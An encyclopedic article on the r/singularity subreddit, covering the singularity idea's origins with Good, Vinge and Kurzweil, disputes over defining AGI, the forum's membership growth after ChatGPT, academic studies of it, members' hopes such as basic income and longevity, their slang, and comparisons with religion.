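# The r/singularity subreddit: its culture, AGI forecasts and changes of mood

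## The subreddit and the idea it is named after

r/singularity is a forum on Reddit, an American discussion site, for people who follow artificial intelligence and the technological singularity: a hypothetical point after which machine intelligence changes the world faster than people can predict. It opened in January 2008 as a meeting place for futurists and stayed small until OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. By late 2026 it had about four million members, and The Hive Index's *About r/singularity*, an entry in a directory of online communities, ranks it first by size among the directory's AI forums. Members post news of AI models, joke about them, and argue over when machines will overtake people and whether that will go well. Much of their vocabulary, and several of the dates they argue about, come from a few writers who were at work long before the forum existed.

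### Good, Vinge and Kurzweil

In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good imagined a machine that could far outdo any person at every intellectual task. Because designing machines is one of those tasks, it could design a better machine than people can, and its successor could do the same, eventually leaving human intelligence far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He also thought it more likely than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century, but nobody did.

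The mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) quoted Good's passage in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a talk at a NASA-sponsored symposium, and gave the idea its lasting name, the singularity. The mathematician John von Neumann had already used the word in a conversation that a colleague reported in 1958, though Vinge thought von Neumann had ordinary technical progress in mind. Vinge used it for the arrival of an intelligence greater than the human one, when people would have to discard their existing models of the world. He thought this could happen in several ways, including computers that "wake up", networks that do the same, close links between brains and machines, and biological improvement of the brain. Knowing that AI enthusiasts had been promising something like this for thirty years, he specified that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or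 after 2030.

Vinge based that forecast largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware. He said it could fail if single neurons compute far more than most people assumed, in which case hardware progress would level off in the early 2000s and superhuman intelligence would never emerge. His essay is gloomier than its reputation among enthusiasts might suggest. He listed human extinction among the possible outcomes, thought it impractical to lock a superhuman machine away, and expected competition between countries and firms to defeat any ban. But he thought people could still choose the starting conditions.

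The inventor and author Ray Kurzweil brought the idea to a much larger public. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he argued from long runs of exponential growth in computing that the singularity would come in 2045, a date recorded in Know Your Meme's *The Singularity*. His other well-known date is 2029, for human-level AI. A second guide to internet memes, also titled *The Singularity* (2026), lists "AGI by 2029, singularity by 2045" as the standard sincere prediction in technology forums and subreddits. That prediction leaves sixteen years between human-level AI and the singularity, whereas Vinge wondered what the world would look like a month or two, or even a day or two, after the breakthrough.

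Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, found three elements in all the careful accounts of the singularity: acceleration, a break in history, and superintelligence. He also found that the word covers two quite different events. In one, machines become superintelligent and may threaten human existence. In the other, people merge with their technology and leave disease and ageing behind. A person who longs for the singularity and a person who dreads it may be picturing different events.

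The psychologist Steven Pinker, quoted by Know Your Meme, objected that being able to imagine a future is no evidence that it is likely, and that processing power does not solve every problem by itself. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) notes a complaint that Kurzweil's empirical case lacks scientific rigour. The novelist Ken MacLeod mocked the singularity as "rapture for nerds", a joke repeated ever since. Objections to hardware trends weaken Kurzweil's argument more than Good's, which does not depend on them. Good's argument does require each improvement to make the next one at least as easy, but most technologies speed up and then level off, so a machine could improve itself for several rounds and still run into diminishing returns.

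### AGI and the other terms

Members mostly use newer words than Good's. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is an AI system that can do most intellectual work about as well as people. Artificial superintelligence, or ASI, is one far better than the best people in nearly every field, which is close to Good's ultraintelligent machine. Takeoff is the period between AGI and ASI, and Eden's survey of the literature covers scenarios from a "hard takeoff" of a few hours to a transition over decades. A timeline is a person's estimate of when AGI, ASI or the singularity will arrive. Alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue what their makers or humanity intend; Good's remark about docility is an early statement of it. According to Eden, serious writers on the danger worry about machines that are indifferent to people, and they dismiss the hostile robots seen in films.

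AGI causes the most trouble of these terms because people who use it agree so little on what it means. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines it as AI that at least matches the breadth and skill of a well-educated adult. The paper tests AI models on ten mental abilities drawn from the psychology of human intelligence, each worth 10% of the score, and a model must score 100% to count as AGI. OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%. GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%, with full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, but zero for storing new long-term memories.

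Whether a system counts as AGI depends on the definition. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) examined the claim that the generative models of the time were already AGI because they outperformed a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. That claim could hold if AGI is defined by performance, but not if it is defined by the full profile of mental abilities or by how efficiently a system learns new skills. The performance and profile definitions both use a well-educated adult as the benchmark, but the first counts the tasks on which the machine does better, while the second requires that no ability be missing. A scale from Google DeepMind places leading language models at "Emerging AGI". The level that matches most older ideas of AGI is "Competent AGI", which no publicly released system had yet reached.

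Forecasts also vary with the wording of the question, sometimes by decades. Aguilera Briones cites expert surveys in which the median date for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers was 2047, but full automation of labour didn't reach a 50% chance until 2116, though the two descriptions sound almost identical. Forum members may therefore give dates ten years apart while agreeing about every existing machine, or give the same date while expecting different things.

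### How Reddit works

Reddit began in 2005 as a single page of links. According to *Why Reddit?* (Vilkins, Carlon and colleagues, 2025), the company let users open their own forums in 2008, and the site has since grown to about 3.5 million of these subreddits. Each subreddit has volunteer moderators, often its founders, who run it. They write its rules and remove content that breaks them, with a good deal of help from automated accounts.

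Readers can vote any post or comment up or down. According to Reddit's app listing, votes raise or lower a post's visibility and feed its author's "karma", a running score. Posts can also carry a label, called flair. Common ones on r/singularity include AI, Discussion, Video, Meme and Shitposting (internet slang for deliberately silly posts). In a small late-2026 tally by the Hive Index, 20 of 67 posts were labelled Meme or Shitposting. Members can also put flair beside their usernames, and some use it to show the year they expect AGI.

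A popular thread soon reaches people who aren't regulars. Reddit's r/popular feed shows the busiest posts from nearly all subreddits to everyone, with or without an account. Chan, Choi and colleagues, in *Examining Algorithmic Curation on Social Media* (2026), recorded the feed's top hundred posts every two minutes for eleven months in 2022 and 2023 and analysed a random 10,000 of them. New comments kept a post on the feed longer and moved it up, and a higher position then brought in more comments. Popular Science pointed out that Reddit's Discover tab also shows posts to people who have switched off other recommendations. Many of the votes on a popular r/singularity thread may therefore come from people who have never subscribed and don't know who Vinge was.

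### The forum before ChatGPT

According to the *Timeline of Reddit*, users could first create their own subreddits in January 2008. Know Your Meme dates r/singularity to the 29th of that month, which makes it one of the earliest user-made subreddits. Its subjects were artificial intelligence and human enhancement, and its one-line description still mentions both.

In spring 2024, the forum's front page carried a longer description in which the moderators promised serious study of the moment when machines pass human intelligence, predicted superintelligence in the near future, and said that people ought to take deliberate action so that the singularity benefits humanity. The text is probably much older than ChatGPT, because the sentence that gives Kurzweil's date for the singularity as 2045 and Vinge's as before 2030 is almost identical to one in a copy of Wikipedia's article *Technological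 singularity* that a university library archived in 2014. The call for deliberate action is the defining belief of Singularitarianism, a movement whose principles the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote down in 2000, the year he helped found an institute for research on safe superintelligence.

The subreddit's rules were light. Members had to stay on topic, be respectful and not advertise, but the rules did not require sources or technical knowledge. The moderators encouraged discussion posts.

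In a thread from about February 2023, *How and when did you learn about the idea of "Technological Singularity"?*, some of the older members described how they had arrived. The most common answer was Kurzweil, through his books, his interviews or a documentary about him. Others came through an Isaac Asimov story, Vinge's novels, the film *Transcendence* or the strategy guide to a computer game. Several dated their interest to around 2000. One had found the forum only about a year earlier, through a recommendation elsewhere on Reddit, and thought the idea was science fiction until they read about current AI models. Another remembered people in the late 1990s or early 2000s forecasting a singularity for 2012, and how disappointing that year turned out to be. These few dozen comments come from people who chose to answer, so they cannot be taken to represent the whole membership, but they fit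 a forum that grew out of books, films and futurist websites more than out of computer science.

Outsiders still notice the subreddit's speculative side. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026) studied how people talk to machines about their lives by sampling eleven subreddits, including r/singularity and forums for chatbot companions, mental health and four world religions.

### Limits of forum evidence

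A subreddit's member count is a poor guide to how many people read or write there. Reddit has moved to showing weekly visitors and activity instead because people can usually post and comment without joining, according to an explanation quoted by Social Media Today. Member counts also include people who subscribed but never returned.

Votes measure something narrower than agreement. In a late-2025 statement reproduced in *Beyond the Front Page of the Internet*, Reddit's management said that visitors to the site's biggest forums come mostly to laugh, ask questions, judge and be entertained. About half of the r/popular posts that Chan and colleagues sampled were images, and only an eighth were plain text. A startling headline or a good joke has an advantage there over a careful argument. *Consumers and Curators* (2017), which tracked a group of Reddit users' activity on the site, found that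 they rarely opened the comments before voting, and that about half of them voted in under 1% of their interactions. A false claim about a new model can therefore get thousands of upvotes even when the comments correct it, because most of the voters never opened them.

The people who write those comments are also a minority. A typical post in Chan and colleagues' sample had a score (upvotes minus downvotes) of about 13,000 and about 750 comments. Even if every comment had come from a different person, voters would have outnumbered commenters many times over. Reddit users also skew young, male, white and educated compared with the public, as *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026) notes about its own data.

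Old threads are missing some comments. For *Hybrid Approaches to Detect Comments Violating Macro Norms on Reddit* (2019), researchers saved comments as people posted them and later checked which ones moderators had removed. In ten months they counted 4.6 million removals across the site, none of them still visible to the public. Archives miss some of this material because a post can disappear before the collecting software reaches it, as *Navigating the Post-API Dilemma* (2024) explains. One check reported in *The anatomy of Reddit* (2018) found that under 1% of posts up to early 2016 were missing outright. But moderators tend to remove insults, spam and rule-breaking, so a forum probably looks calmer in the archive than it did on the night of a disputed release.

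Access has also become harder. Reddit closed its free data service in 2023, and around June 2024 it told web crawlers to stay away. The programmer Simon Willison noted that this left Google as the only search engine that still worked on the site. Outsiders now often have to rely on copies and summaries, and some of the summaries are worthless as evidence. One automated digest, *r/singularity · Thursday, January 1, 2026* (2026), states that its software received no comments to summarise, but its next sentence describes how the community "typically" responds.

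## Growth after ChatGPT

r/singularity grew slowly for its first fourteen years. According to The Hive Index, it added between 5,000 and 42,000 members a year from 2013 to 2021. It then gained 1.6 million in 2023 and 1.8 million in 2024, before growth dropped sharply. The table compares these numbers with The Hive Index's figures for r/artificial, a general AI forum, from *About r/artificial*.

| Year | New members, r/singularity | New members, r/artificial |
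|---|---|---|
| 2013–2017 | 29,000 | 37,000 |
| 2018 | 8,000 | 22,000 |
| 2019 | 17,000 | 29,000 |
| 2020 | 33,000 | 34,000 |
| 2021 | 42,000 | 26,000 |
| 2022 | no figure | no figure |
| 2023 | 1.6 million | 491,000 |
| 2024 | 1.8 million | 342,000 |
| 2025 | 342,000 | 211,000 |
| 2026, to November | 223,000 | 166,000 |
| Total in late 2026 | about 4.0 million | about 1.4 million |

Both series omit 2022. Even without it, the yearly figures for r/singularity add up to about 4.09 million, slightly more than the stated total, so the 2023 figure probably includes the people who joined in 2022.

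Other counts fit the series well. *Excitements and Concerns in the Post-ChatGPT Era* (Qi, Pan and colleagues, 2023), a University of Rochester study, reported "over 955,000" members around mid-2023. The forum's front page showed 2,264,966 subscribers in spring 2024, and adding up the yearly figures gives about 2.3 million for that date. A copy of the *Subreddits Similar To* page on the keyword-alert site Notifier, saved in January 2026, showed 3,809,357 members, compared with about 3.87 million from the series.

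The latest figures are harder to trace. The Hive Index credits its data to GummySearch, a Reddit research tool that closed on 30 November 2025, according to the marketing blog Create and Grow. Reddit itself moved away from member counts in September 2025, saying that they often reflected a forum's age more than its current activity (Tubefilter, 2025). Age explains little of r/singularity's member count, since about five in six of its members joined in 2023 and 2024, or perhaps late in 2022.

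Growth since then has been modest for a forum this large. In 2024, about 150,000 new members joined in an average month. Between December 2025 and November 2026, 14,000 to 22,000 joined in most months, with the exception of September 2026, when 39,000 joined.

### Newcomers and veterans

The subreddit added about 129,000 members through 2021, or roughly 3% of today's membership. This slightly understates the membership before ChatGPT because it leaves out most of 2022. But even if 2022 had added twice as many members as 2021, the share would rise only to about 5%.

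With proportions like these, the average view on the forum could change a lot without any veteran changing their mind. Suppose, for illustration, that 80% of veterans expected AGI within ten years but only 40% of newcomers did. Because newcomers heavily outnumbered veterans, the figure for the whole forum would fall from 80% to about 41%. Someone who compared threads from 2021 and 2024 might wrongly conclude that the old members had lost faith.

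The effect on what people read on the subreddit would be smaller if veterans posted more than newcomers. If each veteran wrote ten times as much as each newcomer, veterans would still write a quarter of all comments, and half of the comments would come from people with the early date. Voting might shift more than commenting because it takes little effort and casual visitors can also vote. Only a study that followed the same accounts over several years could show how much of the shift came from users changing their minds and how much came from changes in membership.

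Some enthusiasts thought the crowd had changed for the worse. Notifier's list of related forums includes one with 125 members, whose founders describe it as a "pro-singularity, pro-AI alternative" to r/singularity and three other large forums because they "became overpopulated". The description shows the founders' irritation, but it is weak evidence of what the newcomers believed. r/accelerate is a better-known breakaway forum of the same kind.

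### Why the forum grew

ChatGPT probably explains the first wave of growth. Qi and colleagues cite an estimate that the chatbot had 100 million monthly users by January 2023, two months after its release. By the middle of that year, r/singularity had perhaps seven times as many members as at the end of 2021. Its audience also overlapped with that of r/ChatGPT. *Exploratory Data Analysis*, part of a Georgetown University student project, looked at the most active 1% of contributors across a group of mostly AI and technology subreddits and found some of the strongest links between r/ChatGPT and r/singularity.

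r/singularity gained more members in 2024 than in 2023, which ChatGPT's novelty does not explain well. Later in 2023, Sherwood News' *Subpar* reported that r/ChatGPT, then at 2.8 million members, was growing more slowly. Its daily comments had dropped to roughly half their April level, and so had Google searches for the chatbot's name. The most popular post of the previous month was a meme complaining that the tool had got dumber. If r/singularity had grown only because of interest in ChatGPT, its growth should have slowed too.

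The two forums may have come to serve different purposes. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* describes how the chatbot became an everyday product for the people who posted about it. In January 2023, 61% of the posts asking for help were about how to use it. By November 2025 that had fallen to 26%, while complaints that it wasn't working as expected had risen from 17% to 32%. People who wanted to argue about where AI was heading may have found r/singularity more interesting by then. But the paper doesn't trace where anyone went, and r/artificial, which was just as open to general talk about AI, gained fewer members in 2024 than in 2023.

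Reddit as a whole was also growing, but far too slowly to explain the subreddit's growth. Social Media Today reported that the site had 52 million daily users in 2020 and 57 million in 2022. NDTV's *Reddit Recap 2023 Shows AI, Hamas-Israel Conflict, AITA As Most Popular Trends* (2023) reported more than 70 million in October 2023, and Fortune (2026) reported more than 120 million in June 2026. Reddit's daily users therefore roughly doubled after 2022. If r/singularity had grown at the same rate, it would have gone from 129,000 members to about 270,000.

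The remaining explanation is that Reddit's software automatically recommended the forum to people who had never looked for it. The evidence is circumstantial, but a comparison with r/artificial makes it plausible. On these figures, r/artificial was slightly larger than r/singularity at the end of 2021. Both forums then had the same AI news to discuss on the same growing site, yet r/singularity gained more than three times as many members as r/artificial in 2023 and more than five times as many in 2024. The slowdown in 2025 was also uneven, with additions falling by 81% at r/singularity and 38% at r/artificial.

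A fall that steep looks more like the sudden loss of a source of subscribers than a decline in public interest. It could also have happened if most Reddit users who might want to join had done so by the end of 2024, but that would not explain why r/singularity pulled so far ahead in the first place. Its mix of jokes and startling headlines may have spread better through Reddit's feeds. If so, the effects of recommendation and popularity would be hard to separate, because a post that does well reaches more strangers, some of them subscribe, and the next post starts with a larger audience.

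### Posts and comments

If many people joined because a feed suggested it, most of them should rarely post, and the posting figures support this. The Georgetown students counted 37,112 posts on r/singularity between June 2023 and July 2024, or about 2,650 a month. *In Generative AI We (Dis)Trust?* (Pessianzadeh, Sultana and colleagues, 2025) reports 77,729 from ChatGPT's release to the end of June 2025. The difference is about 40,600 posts over the other seventeen months, or about 2,400 a month.

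Six of those seventeen months came before the students' period and eleven came after it. Even if nobody had posted in the first six, the later rate would have been only about 40% higher than the students' figure. Membership grew from under a million in June 2023 to about 3.7 million two years later. The subtraction is rough because the two teams collected their data separately, and comments may have grown faster than posts. Still, posting would have risen far more if new members had posted as much as old ones.

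r/singularity nonetheless had 1,166,552 comments in the student dataset, more than any other AI forum except r/ChatGPT, which had four times as many posts.

| Forum | Posts | Comments | Comments per post |
|---|---|---|---|
| r/Futurology (future technology and society) | 15,884 | 898,463 | 57 |
| r/singularity | 37,112 | 1,166,552 | 31 |
| r/LocalLLaMA (running language models at home) | 31,020 | 425,095 | 14 |
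| r/ChatGPT | 145,862 | 1,748,893 | 12 |
| r/MachineLearning (research) | 37,191 | 146,901 | 4 |

The most likely reason for the gap is the kind of post each subreddit attracts. A question about a login problem on r/ChatGPT needs one good answer, and a research paper on r/MachineLearning needs readers who understand it, but anyone can have an opinion on whether machines will take their job. The students' results give this some support. In their "social and policy" group, which included r/singularity, r/Futurology and the political forum r/neoliberal, statements drew more comments and higher scores than questions did.

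Posts averaged 31 comments, but the median post in the social and policy group had one, and the busiest had almost 20,000. Discussion was concentrated in a small number of threads.

The students also compared activity in fourteen subreddits in the two weeks before and after major model releases, and usually found a jump in posts and scores. Most of these jumps faded within about six weeks. They were largest in forums devoted to a particular product, such as r/ChatGPT and r/ClaudeAI, so r/singularity seems to have depended less on any one company's launches.

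### The University of Rochester study

The best-known academic study to include r/singularity covers the months when the newcomers were first arriving. Qi and colleagues searched Reddit for AI-related words such as "ChatGPT", "OpenAI", "Midjourney" and "AI", and collected comments posted between 30 November 2022 and 8 June 2023. Removing duplicates and automated posts left 33,912 comments from 388 subreddits, which software sorted into 232 topics by similarity of meaning. The largest topic, whether AI is conscious or truly intelligent, had 1,488 comments, compared with 581 for jobs and automation.

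To judge mood, the team had GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, label each comment positive, neutral or negative. Two of the researchers labelled 200 comments themselves as a check. The model's agreement with them was 0.7, where 1 is perfect, which is good enough for comparing large groups but leaves many individual comments mislabelled. Positive comments outnumbered negative ones on r/singularity, r/OpenAI and r/ChatGPT, while negative comments outnumbered positive ones on r/technology, r/Futurology and r/artificial.

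The study attracted attention for its finding on polarisation. The researchers used a program to count words associated with particular feelings in the ten forums with the most comments. They classed seven forums as technology-centred, including r/singularity, and three as not: r/Futurology, the stock-trading forum r/wallstreetbets, and r/slatestarcodex, which is for readers of a blog that often discusses AI. Comments in the technology forums contained more words for both positive and negative emotion. Jiebo Luo, who led the research, suggested in the University of Rochester's announcement that these commenters held stronger opinions because they knew more about the subject.

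The evidence for that is thin. The program reports percentages of words, so the difference in negative emotion, 0.102, is about one extra word per thousand. The difference in positive emotion was about half as large and passed only the loosest of the paper's three tests of statistical significance. Nobody measured how much the commenters knew, and higher averages for both kinds of word don't show that a forum has split into camps, since the averages would also rise if every member were both excited and worried, as people often are about r/singularity's subject.

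The division into technology and other forums is doubtful too, since r/Futurology is largely about technology. The university's announcement went further than the paper by contrasting the "tech community" with the general public, which three subreddits can hardly represent. It also described the non-technology forums as tending to see AI as a force for good. However, two of the three had more negative comments than positive ones, and the technology forums were more positive in tone overall.

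r/singularity supplied more of the data than any other forum: 6,797 comments by 2,674 people, a fifth of the whole collection and 44% of the comments from the seven technology forums. The result for "technology forums" is thus to a large extent a result about r/singularity, though the paper gives no separate word-count figures for it. The researchers attributed its first place to its large and active membership. But r/ChatGPT supplied only 853 comments, and in the following year it was much the busier of the two, so the ranking probably owes more to which threads the search happened to return. Most forums contributed far less: the 378 outside the top ten averaged about 40 comments each. Even r/singularity's 6,797 are few for six months of talk: at the rate the Georgetown students recorded over the next fourteen months, its members wrote that many in two and a half days.

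## What members hope for and how they talk

Four hopes recur in r/singularity threads: an end to compulsory work, cures for disease and ageing, material abundance, and virtual worlds that feel real. No survey has measured how many members share each one. Kurzweil promised most of this before the forum had many readers. A critical book chapter, *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), lists his predictions that machines will end poverty and disease, and that people will become funnier, sexier and better at music and live as long as they want. In spring 2024 the forum's front page carried a quotation from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, expressing many of the same hopes. He wanted a great education for everyone, a cure for every disease, space exploration, new physics and "more abundance".

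### Work and income

If AGI costs less than a human worker, employers have little reason to hire people for intellectual work, and with capable robots the same is true of physical work. Production could then rise while wages fell. The usual proposal for supporting people without wages is a universal basic income (UBI), a regular state payment to everyone, whether or not they work. Members who like the idea look forward to spending their time on whatever interests them.

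For this to happen, machines must do physical jobs as well as mental ones cheaply, since a society that still needs nurses and plumbers can't let everybody stop working. Governments must also be able to tax the machines' owners, and must remain willing to do so after most voters have lost the power to strike. *Controlling the capital after AGI*, from the AI trends research group Epoch AI, treats a basic income as fragile for this reason and compares it with a state investment fund and with "universal basic capital", in which citizens hold shares of their own. Either form of ownership would give citizens more control than a monthly payment, though how much more depends partly on whether the shares carry votes.

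Sceptical members make a similar point. One thought that "UBI would be insufficient if 20 people owned everything", as quoted in The Lurk Report's *The Singularity Is Becoming a Deployment Problem*, a newsletter digest of one month on the forum in spring 2026. Outside the forum, Elon Musk has proposed a "Universal HIGH INCOME", paid by federal cheque, as the best answer to unemployment caused by AI. Scott Santens, who runs a charity that campaigns for basic income, called this "a marketing tactic", according to Slashdot's *Tech CEOs Call for a Universal Basic Income*.

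Members were already arguing about ownership in an r/singularity thread from early 2023. One expected control over AI to snowball, as it has among the big technology companies, until everyone else was at the mercy of whichever system became dominant. Another called technology "the great equalizer" and pointed out that a middle-class person in a rich country now lives better than a medieval king. That comparison is a fair reply to the claim that only owners gain from new technology, but it is a poor guide to what happens after AGI. For most of the time since the Middle Ages, employers needed ordinary people's labour and had to pay for it, and AGI would remove that need.

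Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* summarises another blogger's argument that inequality could become permanent. If AI does all the work, including founding companies, nobody can earn their way up. If AI also gives everyone equally good investment advice, every fortune grows at the same rate, and a family a thousand times richer than its neighbour will still be a thousand times richer a century later. The neighbour might be rich by today's standards, but a person who starts with nothing to invest gets nothing from this growth unless somebody gives them a share.

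### Disease and ageing

Members who hope for medical advances see disease and ageing as hard problems of understanding that enough intelligence can solve. Their main term is "longevity escape velocity", the point at which medicine adds at least a year to remaining life expectancy for every year that passes.

Suppose a 50-year-old can expect to live another 30 years. If medical progress adds a fifth of a year annually, those 30 years become 37 and a half. If it adds a full year annually, they never run out. A person therefore only has to survive until treatments are improving that fast, even if ageing hasn't yet been cured. This gives some members a personal stake in the date of AGI. For a 60-year-old, AGI arriving in 2029 rather than 2060 could mean living for centuries instead of dying at the usual age. The same reasoning leads some of them to argue that delaying AI causes avoidable deaths.

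Living much longer would require treatments for ageing itself, since someone cured of cancer at 85 still has an 85-year-old heart. It would also require a way to find out whether those treatments work. *A mini-rant abut AI and longevity*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, contrasts medicine with the development of image and text generators. Developers could look at a picture or a paragraph, see what was wrong and quickly adjust the model. Researchers can't observe a treatment's long-term effects and side effects in people that quickly. A drug meant to add twenty years of life could take decades to test. Researchers might instead use an early sign of slower ageing, such as a change in the blood, but they would first have to establish that it predicts how long people live. This is a strong objection to the idea that cures will follow within a year or two of AGI, but a much weaker one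 to the idea that they will come eventually.

In 2009 Kurzweil claimed that by 2024 technology would be able to return him to a biological age of forty. *Machines of Loving Grace* observes that this doesn't seem to have worked out. He has continued to predict longevity escape velocity.

### Abundance and virtual worlds

Most goods cost money because they take work to make and because energy and materials are limited. *A 'celebration society' will emerge as abundance becomes civilization's natural state* (Kolber, 2023) names three things that could together remove those limits: intelligence from AI, matter from asteroid mining, and energy from clean sources. AGI would directly supply only the first. The other two need an enormous amount of machinery, which optimists expect AI to design and robots to build.

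Even then some things would stay scarce. Machines can't make more coastline, so most people still couldn't have a house on a particular beach, even if everyone could afford one. People also want some things, such as a title or the best seats, partly because others don't have them. "Abundance" is plausible if it means plenty of food, housing and medicine for everyone, but the idea that everyone could have everything is hard to make sense of.

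Virtual worlds are one way round the shortage of beaches, since a simulated beach needs only computing power. Members call the most complete version FDVR (full-dive virtual reality), a simulation that reaches all the senses, so that the user feels physically present. In *Thoughts on FDVR*, the blogger vatsadev noticed that nobody outside r/singularity seemed to use the abbreviation, and that searches for it kept leading back to the forum. He had also never heard a professor claim to be working towards FDVR.

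vatsadev went through the senses one at a time. Headsets and spatial audio already do a fair job of sight and sound. Smell would need further progress in digitising odours, and taste could perhaps wait. Touch is much harder, because a suit would have to press on the skin and also stop the wearer's arm when it meets a virtual wall, and he didn't know how anyone would do that. For walking he imagined a floor of small moving tiles. He thought that something close to FDVR might be possible in two or three decades by this route, and he dismissed the forum's own favourite route, in which a superintelligence supplies nanobots and a brain chip, as "insane". A brain implant could in principle handle every sense at once, but it would need long safety trials in people, so it runs into the same problem as the cures for ageing.

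He again worried about ownership, this time of FDVR. In the bad version he imagined, one company controls the virtual worlds and overcharges for them. Its users want the company to fail but can't bear to lose the worlds it runs.

Some hopes are more modest. In spring 2024, a member admitted to taking far too many photographs and buying hard drives to store them, because sorting the photos would take too long. The member hoped AGI would one day sort them, and perhaps recreate the scenes well enough to step back into them.

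### Slang and running jokes

Members use many terms besides AGI and ASI. An "accelerationist" wants AI developed as fast as possible. A "doomer" expects it to bring catastrophe, and the word is usually dismissive. "Luddite", after the English textile workers who smashed machines in the 1810s, is a common insult for people who object to AI. One post in spring 2024 asked whether "Luddites" would stop being angry if image generators paid artists royalties. Sceptics who respond to each new AI ability by demanding a harder one are said to be "moving the goalposts". Members call a profession "cooked" when AI seems about to replace it.

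The best-known phrases are "it's so over" and "we're so back", both general internet slang. Members of r/singularity typically use the first when a model disappoints or a rumour suggests that progress is slowing, and the second when the next impressive result appears, which may be the same week. "It's so over" can also mean nearly the opposite, that AI has become so good that something human is finished. Whoever posted "This is AI… It's so over", which was on the front page in spring 2024, was presumably impressed.

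Nobody seems to have studied why "we're so back" and "it's so over" appeal to members of this forum, but the reasons are easy to guess at. People who are waiting for one enormous event have little to report on most days. The two phrases let them treat any scrap of news as a step towards the event or away from it, and enjoy the changes of mood together. Both are so exaggerated that nobody is embarrassed when the mood reverses. Neither phrase makes a prediction, so members can keep using them without being proved wrong.

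Other jokes make sense only to people who follow the AI companies closely. Another post from that spring was titled just "Found Ilya", a reference to Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, who had hardly appeared in public since the board's failed attempt to remove Altman the previous November. In 2026, The Lurk Report found members joking that Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, would account for 100% of the world's economic output within 21 months. The joke extends a growth curve until the result is absurd, and the forum's serious forecasts also rely on extending curves.

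Some members also joke about submitting to AI. One promised to serve the "AI overlords" gladly in return for a life of following a passion instead of working. A Reddit user elsewhere claimed to be polite to chatbots so that the machines would spare them after the revolution. It is hard to tell how much people who make these jokes are mocking the hopes and how much they are admitting to them with slight embarrassment.

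### The comparison with religion

Critics compared belief in the singularity to religion long before ChatGPT. In *The Technological Singularity*, a master's thesis in English, Stephens (2015) called Kurzweil the idea's "grand messianic figure". He also traced part of the idea to Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a Jesuit palaeontologist who expected human intelligence to evolve towards an "Omega Point" resembling the mind of God. Stephens added that most enthusiasts think of themselves as thoroughly secular.

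In *Prompts and Prayers*, Chereș, Groza and colleagues (2026) looked for religious ideas about AI on Reddit. They use "GPTheology" to mean treating ChatGPT and similar models as half-divine oracles. They searched six subreddits, including r/singularity, r/Futurology and r/Christianity, for phrases on four themes: AI as a god, AI as a saviour, prophecies about AI, and prayer or ritual. For each theme they collected the 30 top-ranked posts from the relevant forums and up to ten comments on each post, for a total of 2,051 texts.

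A small language model then pulled out the "religious or spiritual points" in each text, 7,857 in all. Software compared these statements by meaning, and the model replaced each closely matching pair with a summary. Repeating this until no close matches remained produced 29 trees, each with a broad theme at its root and the original statements at the ends of its branches. The researchers matched the results to parts of a religion, with the singularity as the apocalypse, superintelligence as God, a prompt as a prayer, and mind uploading as eternal life.

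The study shows that some people on Reddit talk this way. It cannot show how common such talk is on r/singularity, because the search phrases included "AI god" and "worship AI", and the results for all six forums are pooled. Other phrases would have caught people with nothing religious in mind. "Singularity is near" is almost the title of Kurzweil's book, and "I talk to ChatGPT every day" describes an ordinary habit. The model was used to extract religious points and found nearly four per text. Chereș and colleagues took the users' religious language as confirmation that the comparison arose naturally, but they had searched for that language. A random sample of threads from each forum would have been a much better test.

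*Emotional Support with Conversational AI* describes r/singularity in one line and reports no separate findings for it. The researchers did not select posts by religious phrases, but collected the last 500 from each of eleven subreddits and kept 5,370 after discarding unrelated ones. The comments they quote are about companionship, distress and spiritual guidance, and mostly aren't attributed to a particular subreddit. They do distinguish the Muslim and Christian communities, where they found that most commenters doubted that chatbots were reliable on matters of faith.

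The anthropologist Beth Singler's papers of 2020 and 2023, which Chereș and colleagues summarise, describe people who speculate about AI as a new god or feel "blessed by the algorithm", as if software had done them a divine favour. Shanahan and Singler (2024) explain in *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* that ethnographers doing this kind of work set aside whether a belief is true and ask where its images come from and who shares them. This method can show that talk of the singularity borrows from religion, but it leaves open whether AGI is coming.

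Shanahan and Singler also discuss "hyperstition", a word some accelerationists use for a story that helps to make itself true. Belief that AGI is coming may well hasten it by attracting money and engineers. But a belief can be self-fulfilling without being religious, as when fear that a bank will fail causes a run that makes it fail.

In the early 2023 thread, one member replied that transhumanism, the movement to improve human bodies and minds through technology, shares religion's interest in immortality but makes no claims about gods or the creation of the world. A commenter in *The Singularity as Religion*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, argued that if the singularity is a religion, it is the only one with "a plausible mechanism of action". The response there was that people also practise religion together, through worship, rites of passage, study of texts, devotion to leaders and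 gifts of money. Members of r/singularity do little of this. They read Kurzweil and try to persuade doubters, but they hold no weddings and pay no dues, and The Lurk Report treats distrust of AI chief executives as normal on the subreddit.

The member who defended transhumanism came closer to faith when explaining why AGI is inevitable. They argued that rival countries would ignore a ban, which people can check against the history of arms control. But they also argued that every attempt to stop technological change for good has failed and always will, a conviction about the future that no evidence available today could settle.

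The strongest reply is that the forum's forecasts have dates and can therefore fail, as Kurzweil's did in 2024. According to Stephens, the historian Henry Adams used a formula for accelerating progress to predict the great change for 2025, which has also passed. Still, religious movements set dates too. The followers of the American preacher William Miller expected Christ to return in October 1844, and when he didn't, some decided that the date was right and that they had misunderstood the event. Forum members whose year arrives without AGI can similarly switch to an easier definition and declare the forecast correct.

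## From GPT-4 to o3: excitement and doubt in 2023 and 2024

In 2023 and 2024, members had a new model, leak or rumour to react to every few weeks. People who follow AI were astonished by GPT-4, then talked of a plateau, and then were astonished by o3, with several smaller reversals in between. The simplest explanation is that mood depends less on how good a new model is than on how it compares with expectations.

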